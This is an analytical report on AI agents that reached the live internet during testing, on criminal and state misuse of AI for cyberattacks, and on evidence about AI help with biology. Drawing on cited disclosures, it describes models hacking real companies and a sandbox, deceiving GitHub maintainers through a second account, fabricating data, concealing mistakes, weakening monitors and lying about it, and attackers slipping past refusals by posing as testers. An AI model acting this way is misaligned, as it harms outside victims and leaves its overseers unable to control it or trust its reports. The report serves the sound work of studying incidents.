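After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that its model, Claude, had reached the internet. In six, Claude had broken into real organisations. Four of the six involved the same target, because the exercise's fictional company shared its name with a real web domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one and attacked it. It obtained credentials and access to a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious damage it found.

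In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python code, expecting a fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so it was online. One was a security firm's malware scanner, and the model used credentials captured there to get further into the firm, which it had not known existed. In the sixth, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application by well-known methods. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

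A spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case came from the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" (*Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* added, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a full retrospective. OpenAI (2026) described another case at Irregular, in which a fictional target's name again matched a real domain.

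Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"* (Willison, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until the newspaper contacted it in September. Google said it had not disclosed the intrusions because Gemini had done no harm and had ended each one once it determined that the company was real.

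At least three of the four cases began with the same company's misconfigured environment, and none of those models had to defeat a sandbox, so these should not be counted as separate discoveries by four developers that their models break out of tests. The cases show that models can respond differently to similar mistakes, since Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped when they recognised a real target and Opus 4.7 did not.

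### A false identity on GitHub

AISI deliberately gave the agents an open internet connection. It ran seven models through two simulated networks, for 122 runs in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most in a single sustained line of activity.

According to AISI's technical report, as Willison describes it, the agent searched GitHub and found a software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code and created a second account to endorse it as if another person had reviewed it. It also emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. When a user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then waited a few minutes before backing up the denial from the second account so that the support would look independent.

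ABC News wrote that Mythos 5 had hacked into an unauthorised system, but AISI describes the agent's most serious attempts as unsuccessful. A maintainer refused its code, though the agent did briefly gain access to an isolated environment where a suspicious member of the public was examining the code. AISI admits that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and was stopped by vigilant people rather than a technical barrier.

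GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less elaborate. It found an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, used it to investigate the simulated network, and registered accounts with outside services while doing so. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup did not work. OpenAI reports that neither action was necessary to complete the task. Mythos 5 had left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused some of its accounts and files.

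### Research tasks on the open web

The Australian breach began with a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026), whereas in hacking exercises someone has asked the agent to attack something. On 18 June an OpenAI model found a way to make a government server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without a private account or password. It accessed both public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

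OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after the Hugging Face attack. The intrusion therefore happened during model development rather than customer use. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post drawing on press reports and OpenAI's account, describes what followed. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, with a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Officials read it the next day but didn't alert the national signals intelligence agency until 15 September. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

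By mid-October, OpenAI had listed 19 cases of misbehaving agents on a public page. (The match with AISI's 19 actions is a coincidence.) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model got past access controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. OpenAI has not named the government, so it is unclear whether this was part of the Australian breach. In another critical case, a model that had been searching for public data ended up changing an organisation's live systems.

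A third model, from the GPT-5.6 Sol family, needed to make a payment during a test in June. It used a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, which nobody had given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

Some of the other cases did no direct harm to outsiders but would worry anyone who relies on an agent's reports. One model looked for exposed credentials and, when it couldn't find the earnings figures it wanted, made them up. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left notes for their later selves on how to conceal mistakes. An unreleased model from the Astra family, which succeeds GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers and feel "no obligation to be subservient". Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions. These instructions sound more like science fiction than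 anything else in the series, though the published extracts express a wish for independence and no wish to hurt anyone.

OpenAI's training may have encouraged some of this behaviour. In the hospital-bed case, another AI model grading the answers marked some of them correct without consistently flagging how the agent had obtained the data. On 6 October, a different automated grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic.

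### What happens with safeguards on

The best evidence about ordinary work comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It describes a model trained to work alone for long periods, which some staff were using under monitoring. While attempting a public benchmark for training small language models quickly, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's rules asked for results on GitHub. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub anyway. On another occasion, it evaded a security scanner and told the user that it was doing so.

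Monitoring limited the consequences because it allowed OpenAI to notice the pattern, suspend access and build new safeguards. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that the improvement came mainly from catching attempts, and that the model was still inclined to make them. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions better, but did not say how much less often the model now tried to break them.

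Several developers also reported that GPT-5.6, a public model, had deleted files and entire databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents. The evidence is thin, since the entry is an AI-generated summary of press reports and doesn't establish what each user had allowed. Still, these systems weren't set up to test hacking skill, and the users lost real data.

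In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It drew 24 of them from public documents and believes that most of those occurred in real use. Both overreach and deception occurred in 25 of the 44 incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

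METR first assembled the catalogue for an assessment in February and March, and later events make that conclusion less comforting. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

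So agents can still be dangerous with safeguards on, although the known damage has been smaller. Every confirmed break-in at an outside organisation described here happened during testing or training. The safeguards may not explain the difference, because the tasks differed too. Agents in the tests were told to hack something, often something very hard to hack, while a customer's agent is more likely to be doing something like editing a spreadsheet. Anthropic states that the protections on its public models would have blocked what Claude did, but it does not describe repeating the exercises with those protections on. The Medicare case shows the risk of relying on protections designed for hacking requests, because a classifier is unlikely to block a request for health statistics.

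### Loose instructions or known limits

Agents may have exceeded their tasks either by doing what vague instructions and open access allowed or by recognising a limit and crossing it.

The first explains much of what happened at Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The company calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software in which a model runs). AISI told its agents that some systems were off limits, but not how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody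 wanted.

The same tests also contain evidence for the second explanation. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that it was attacking a real system, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026. This false belief may have been sincere, but it also allowed the attack to go ahead.

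AISI's case is harder to judge. The agent's efforts to look innocent on GitHub suggest that it knew the maintainers would object, but an agent that thought it was deceiving fictional people would have done the same. AISI says the evidence about what the agent believed is mixed. In some runs, the agent overstepped despite having everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts don't fully explain its behavior.

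Vague wording is a weaker excuse in several of OpenAI's cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes agents that were told to use only local files but uploaded them to public websites so that other agents could retrieve them. The model that used the cryptocurrency wallet questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the money was "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have stolen it. The model that took the hospital data repeatedly questioned whether its actions were ethical but carried on. The model that posted the benchmark results had conflicting rules about where to post them, but no instruction to break through the sandbox.

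Loose instructions and open access therefore explain why many of the agents came up against a limit, but, as in the Hugging Face attack, they don't explain why some reasoned that they could cross it. Clearer instructions would probably have prevented some of these incidents with little effort, and Anthropic thinks that plainly stating which systems were in scope might have kept Claude off the internet altogether. But in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing the test environments a "losing battle".

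Anthropic sees a hint of progress because its newest model was the one that stopped, but it cautions that three uncontrolled incidents are weak evidence. AISI's findings are a further reason for caution, since Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and showed the most deceptive conduct in any of these tests.

### Why the counts do not give a rate

The public knows about most of these incidents because a developer chose to disclose them. OpenAI's reporting framework is voluntary, and Google decided that its three break-ins did not warrant an announcement. Outsiders have found other cases by searching the web. After OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, researchers traced what appeared to be the same company's agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Those agents had permission to use the web,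 so they did not need to escape a sandbox. In one instance, they queried an FBI site for public crime statistics using access keys that other people had left exposed.

OpenAI's long list may therefore reflect closer scrutiny and more disclosure as well as worse behaviour, so it is not a sound basis for ranking the company against its rivals. METR warns that developers could have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

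Few sources report how many runs went without incident, so rates can seldom be calculated. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs (about 43 per million) cannot be compared with AISI's 10 runs out of 122 (about 82,000 per million), because Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, while AISI counted any unsanctioned action, in a test with an open connection and some faulty prompts. AISI's runs were also not independent, since some agents built on what others had left behind. This weakens the comparison between models in that test, where Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

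The closest figure to a rate of misbehaviour in everyday work comes from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that the system reviewed tens of millions of runs and that the most common kinds of misbehaviour each affected less than 1 per cent. This is a loose upper limit, since 1 per cent of ten million runs would be 100,000 cases, and the categories include both trivial and serious behaviour.

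Other published percentages measure cheating on tests. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, 7.8 per cent. An agent can cheat without harming anyone outside the test, so these figures do not measure the rate of harmful incidents.

No developer appears to have published how many serious incidents occur per million ordinary agent tasks. AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its old test transcripts for behaviour it missed at the time, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A full count from that search would improve estimates of how often incidents occur in tests, but a rate for customers' agents would have to come from the companies that run them.

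## Criminals and spies using AI for cyberattacks

In misuse, a person tells an AI to attack a real organisation, which nobody did in the earlier cases. The attacker usually uses a model that anyone can buy or download. Spies and criminals have used AI to steal data from companies and governments on several continents. It is less clear how much of that theft depended on AI, partly because most of the evidence comes from firms that sell AI or protection against hackers.

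### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and spent ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group had roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

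The operators got around Claude's safety training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms running defensive tests, and by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless one at a time. This worked long enough to launch the campaign, until the sustained activity exposed it.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It searched the targets' networks, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the figures were two to six hours and five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was therefore about 1 to 14 per cent,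 which roughly fits the estimate.

But time is a poor measure of responsibility, because in those few minutes people chose the targets and gave permission to go further. Some researchers also questioned how autonomous the attack was, according to press reports listed in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Anthropic estimated the share from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and did not include the data others would need to check the estimate.

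Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The team broke into a handful of its 30 targets, and nobody knows how many it would have broken into without AI. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the damage. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI can carry out most of the steps in a real attack, but much weaker evidence of how much harm resulted.

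### Russian spies and data thieves

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described more operations that the company had disrupted, this time between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas ranging from fraud to biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't represent ordinary misuse.

Anthropic suspects a group it calls GTG-20006 of spying for Russia. One of the group's operators speaks Russian, and its activity matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, so not all of them were necessarily victims.

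Some of the losses are well documented. The group copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

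People directed the operation and stepped in mainly to refine its automated routines. AI agents set up the phishing sites (fake pages that trick people into giving up their logins), ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious software and, if so, altered it until the products no longer recognised it. Defenders normally set spies back each time they learn to spot one of the spies' tools. Anthropic believes automation could reverse this, "at least in theory".

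The second operation was for profit. Anthropic banned several clusters of accounts that it suspects belonged to affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force a payment. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, although Anthropic does not say how many they copied. They claimed they could control the car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but there is no evidence for this beyond their own statements.

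One affiliate broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The thieves typically gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving data from a set of targets, and left it to examine the systems, write programs and keep trying. Very often they may not have understood the systems they were stealing from.

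They also stole access to AI. Companies that build products on Claude hold API keys, which identify the customer to bill. The thieves took such keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under its name. Stolen keys therefore weaken any safeguard that relies on knowing who the customer is.

### More typical misuse

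People who misuse Claude for hacking use it much more often to prepare attacks than to carry out live intrusions. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders (560) used Claude to help develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, as Claude did in the espionage campaign.

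The share of accounts that the study rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The rating is a sum of points for the threat the person poses, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact, not a measure of damage. Because the points are added rather than multiplied, an account can score highly even if it has no known victim or its owner had no clear intention of doing harm. Guru and colleagues chose this method to find worrying cases early, and they warn that a score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

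The researchers also concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. The 832 accounts are those Anthropic banned and had enough detail about, so they may over-represent people who left a lot of evidence behind. Still, the researchers saw more requests in the second half of the year that made sense only if the person was already inside someone's network, so the change probably isn't all due to detection.

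### The ledger of reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online ledger of published reports about attacks since January 2023, gives a broader count. It listed 289 attacks by 17 November 2026. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, told readers of his security newsletter that he built the ledger to find out how much attackers really use AI. It is independent of the AI companies but relies heavily on their reports.

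| Year | Reported attacks | AI carried out some or all of the attack | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

AI carried out the steps of the attack on its own in 25 of the 289 cases, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in the other 197. A person may still have picked the victim and started the program in the 25 autonomous cases, so they are not evidence of machines with hostile motives.

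Miessler grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that the attackers used AI. He marks 146 as confirmed, meaning that the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that AI was used and has evidence such as recovered prompts. He marks another 110 as strong because a credible firm or agency inferred the use of AI from traces such as the style of the code. The last 33 are only suspected, because the evidence is thin, second-hand or based on the attacker's own boasts.

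A case in the ledger can be graded confirmed without having caused harm. One example is a failed attempt in 2024 to impersonate the chief executive of LastPass, a password company, with a cloned voice. The ledger also includes romance scams, which many people wouldn't call hacking. Only 57 of the 289 cases (a fifth) are backed by two or more independent publishers, while 201 rest on one and the other 31 come only from an incident database.

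The number of reported attacks more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but nobody knows how much of the increase reflects more attacks and how much reflects more interest in reporting them. The growing share of attacks carried out by AI is more informative, because a proportional increase in reporting across all kinds of attack would not change it. However, security firms may be more likely to write about an autonomous attack than an AI-written email, because it makes a better story. Both figures also omit unreported attacks.

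### Is AI behind 84 per cent of ransomware attacks?

CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) publicized a much larger figure in October. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs now steal the data as well. The figure comes from Semperis, a company that sells tools to protect and restore the systems that control who can log in to a network.

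Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries rather than examining a fixed set of ransomware attacks. All of them worked at organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*), so the survey excluded companies that had fought off every attempt.

It is also unclear whether the figure counts attacks or victims. Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* presents it as the share of attacks that "weaponized AI in some way", whereas CBS News describes it as a share of victims. The difference matters because 69 per cent of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. If AI played a part in one of three attacks on a company, the company counts towards the share of victims even though the other two attacks had nothing to do with AI.

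"Linked" covers two different situations. Forty per cent of respondents told Semperis that they had been victims of an AI-based attack, and 44 per cent said that attackers had exploited the respondents' own AI agents or systems. These add up to 84, which may be how Semperis arrived at its figure. If so, more than half of the "linked" cases involved attackers exploiting the victim's AI, and those attackers may not have used any AI themselves. A badly secured chatbot is a real problem for a firm, but it is a different danger from criminals with powerful models.

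It is also unclear how respondents knew. An organisation cannot tell from a locked server whether a person or a model wrote the email that let the attackers in. The same doubt applies to a survey by the security firm Proofpoint, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026), in which 65 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said AI had made the attack more effective, for instance through more convincing phishing emails. To judge that, they would need to know how the attack would have gone without AI.

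Investigators who examined the traces attackers left describe a more modest role for AI. In November the security firm Bitdefender described an attack on European schools in which a person and AI agents shared the work. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu calls it the first such case the firm had investigated. Bitdefender might not notice that an email was written by AI, but if AI already ran most ransomware attacks, the firm would probably have seen such a case earlier.

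*INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) gives better evidence that some ransomware criminals consult AI regularly. It reported that the security firm SOCRadar had found seven unprotected servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups. Along with the AI messages, the servers held stolen credentials and 46 versions of the software that locks victims' files. These are the criminals' own records, so they don't depend on a victim's guess, but seven servers cannot show how common the practice is. The 84 per cent is best read as the share of victims who believe AI was involved somehow.

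### From AI use to added harm

Counting attacks in which someone used AI does not measure uplift, the harm that AI adds. Suppose a gang robs ten companies a year without AI and fifteen with it, and steals the same amount from each. All fifteen robberies involve AI, but AI added only five. If the gang instead uses AI to rob the same ten companies sooner, all ten robberies involve AI, but it adds no harm.

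Anthropic assesses how much AI helps cyberattackers in terms of speed, scale and depth. Each affects at least one term in the earlier formula for expected harm: the number of attempts, their chance of success or the harm done when they succeed.

When an attack moves quickly from one stage to the next, defenders have less time to react, so it is more likely to succeed, and the attackers can move on to another victim sooner. In one ShinyHunters case, the thieves went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

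Scale is the number of targets an attacker can handle. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously robbed hotel booking platforms attacked about thirty AI companies in around four days, reusing a method that had worked once with slight changes each time. Reusing a method this way mainly increases the number of attempts.

Depth is how far an attacker can get inside each target and how much use they can make of what they find there. Greater depth mainly increases the harm from each successful attack. The suspected Russian group's analysis of the stolen drone software is an example, because a large archive of code is of little use to someone who cannot understand it.

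Anthropic's cases show AI helping in all three ways, but they don't show how much the attackers could have done without it. ShinyHunters was already notorious for large thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways into companies long before AI. A skilled group might have carried out many of the same thefts more slowly or with more people.

The case that AI adds to attackers' capabilities is stronger where the attacker seems to have had few resources. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using stolen API keys. The activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic believes that attacks of this kind would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This is plausible, though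 it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and if it is right, most of the harm in this case is due to AI.

Data on outcomes give mixed evidence about whether AI has greatly increased the total harm from ransomware. The share of victims who paid a ransom fell from 78 per cent in 2024 to 69 per cent in 2025 and 59 per cent in 2026, according to Semperis. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had been hit, found that the median ransom demand and payment had fallen, but the average cost of recovery had risen. Neither survey can show whether attacks became more numerous, because both include only victims. The results are compatible with either a small AI effect or a large one partly offset by better defences.

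Ransomware clearly harms people. A quarter of the professionals in the Semperis survey said that employees or their relatives had needed medical or psychological treatment because of attackers' threats, Pogorelec reported. But the survey doesn't connect those threats to AI, and criminals can make such threats without a language model.

### Software flaws and stolen passwords

Anthropic considers the risk from AI more pronounced across a cyberattack as a whole than in new ways to exploit software flaws, which many commentators focus on. Many attacks don't depend on a software flaw. Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions began with stolen credentials. In the Sophos survey, exploited flaws were no longer the leading cause of ransomware attacks, as they had been for the previous three years.

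That could change. Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that set up agents to look for unknown flaws around the clock. One of its automated routines produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group used its own test machines to confirm several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

### Who is counting

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell AI or security products. Anthropic sees misuse only of its own model, Claude, and its report on the 2025 campaign also argues that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defence. The security firms survey the market they sell to. Semperis, which protects login systems, emphasises that 87 per cent of attacks compromised such systems. Proofpoint, best known for email security, found that AI was helping criminals write better phishing emails.

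The findings could still be true despite these interests. An AI company has little to gain from telling customers that thieves used its product to rob an airline, although such a disclosure does advertise the product's capabilities. The detailed case studies deserve more weight than the percentages because they describe specific thefts that victims and authorities can check. Anthropic shared its findings with authorities and industry partners where it considered this appropriate, but this is not equivalent to a public audit.

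### What the guarded models show

The misuse Anthropic documented involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case involved Claude Fable or the Mythos class, its most capable models. That case was illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic says Fable and Mythos have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks.

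This is consistent with the safeguards working, but there are other explanations. Criminals had less opportunity to misuse the strongest models. In early June 2026, Guru and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was still studying its most capable model before releasing it to the wider public, so for roughly the first six of the nine months that the September report covers, criminals could not simply sign up to use it. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects, and a user who deceives a model well enough to get past its safeguards may deceive the monitors too.

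Limits on access seem to have stopped at least one determined attacker. The criminal who targeted about thirty AI companies wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic reports that all of them failed. His persistence also suggests that criminals expect stronger models to be worth having. But his failure is little evidence of how well classifiers would hold up once he had an account.

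Spies and thieves did all the damage described in Anthropic's reports with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which also had safeguards. Strong protection for the best model may prevent the worst attacks AI makes possible but not those for which an older model is good enough.

Attackers can also switch to other tools when one company's AI refuses to help them. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its incident monitor, describes a hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek to find and break into systems, while Western AI services refused such tasks because of their safety controls. The refusals had an effect but did not stop the attacks. Free software for turning a model into a hacking agent is also easy to find. Miessler has catalogued 154 such programs, 14 of which have appeared in real attacks.

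Suspected Chinese hackers used open-source AI models to attack Taiwan's government and took more than 2,500 personnel records, CyberScoop reported. Researchers at the Israeli security firm Dream described the attack as "near-autonomous". Hackers who run such models on their own machines have no account for a provider to ban.

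## Biological weapons and the evidence on AI help

AI-assisted hacking has victims who can be counted, but there is no public record of anyone dying from a biological weapon made with AI's help. This form of misuse still often ranks near the top because a single successful attack could kill many people. Grey and Segerie give the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as an example of a catastrophe.

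*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, estimates the danger from attackers who act alone. If AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a fairly complex pathogen, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. GovAI equates this increase to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Those deaths would come from rare epidemics killing an average of about 1.4 million people each (12,000 divided by the rise of 0.85 percentage points), so in most years nobody would die in one.

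If the risk of such an epidemic is 1 per cent a year, there is a 97 per cent chance that three years will pass without one, and nearly a 10 per cent chance of at least one within ten years. The absence of victims so far is therefore weak evidence of safety. It isn't evidence of danger either, so the case for danger depends on an argument with four steps: AI gives more people the necessary knowledge, some of them want to kill, they manage to put the knowledge into practice, and safeguards fail to stop them. An attack needs all four, so the risk stays low if any one of them rarely happens.

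### Knowledge

AI helps people answer hard biology questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of biosecurity tasks, on computers rather than in a laboratory, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The paper appeared in February 2026, so it does not cover models released since.

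The published multiplier of 4.16 looks less impressive beside the underlying accuracy rates. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives these as 5 per cent without AI and 17 per cent with it, so novices with AI were still wrong most of the time. (Those rates give a ratio of 3.4, so 4.16 is presumably an adjusted estimate.) Another objection in the post is that the task most directly about dangerous uses produced the noisiest results.

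The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help, so a model's test score can overstate how much it would help an untrained person. Refusals seem to have made little difference, according to Scale AI, which ran the study with two universities and the biosecurity research group SecureBio.

### Practice

Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, tested whether this kind of help carries over to a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use LLMs as well. From late June to late August 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Staff set the goals but gave no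 technical instruction, and assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4 and o3, all without safety classifiers.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range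 includes both a slight hindrance and a substantial benefit.

AI may still help despite this result. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

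Few similar trials exist. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot funded by Los Alamos National Laboratory, used ChatGPT models including o1. It found no significant difference either, but it had only ten participants. These trials are also slow. METR (2026) reports that Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, and developers had released newer models by the time the results came out.

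### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Sceptics took the trial as support for a long-standing view that the real obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing rather than reading. Some results fit this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI users thought less of their assistants as the weeks went by.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that a lack of manual skill may explain less of the failure than the original analysis suggested. One step, done on a computer, was to choose which of the supplied materials to combine. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 AI users who reached this step as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, went on to succeed in the laboratory. Many of the 56 had in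 fact asked for wrong materials along with the right ones. In their final attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 per cent.

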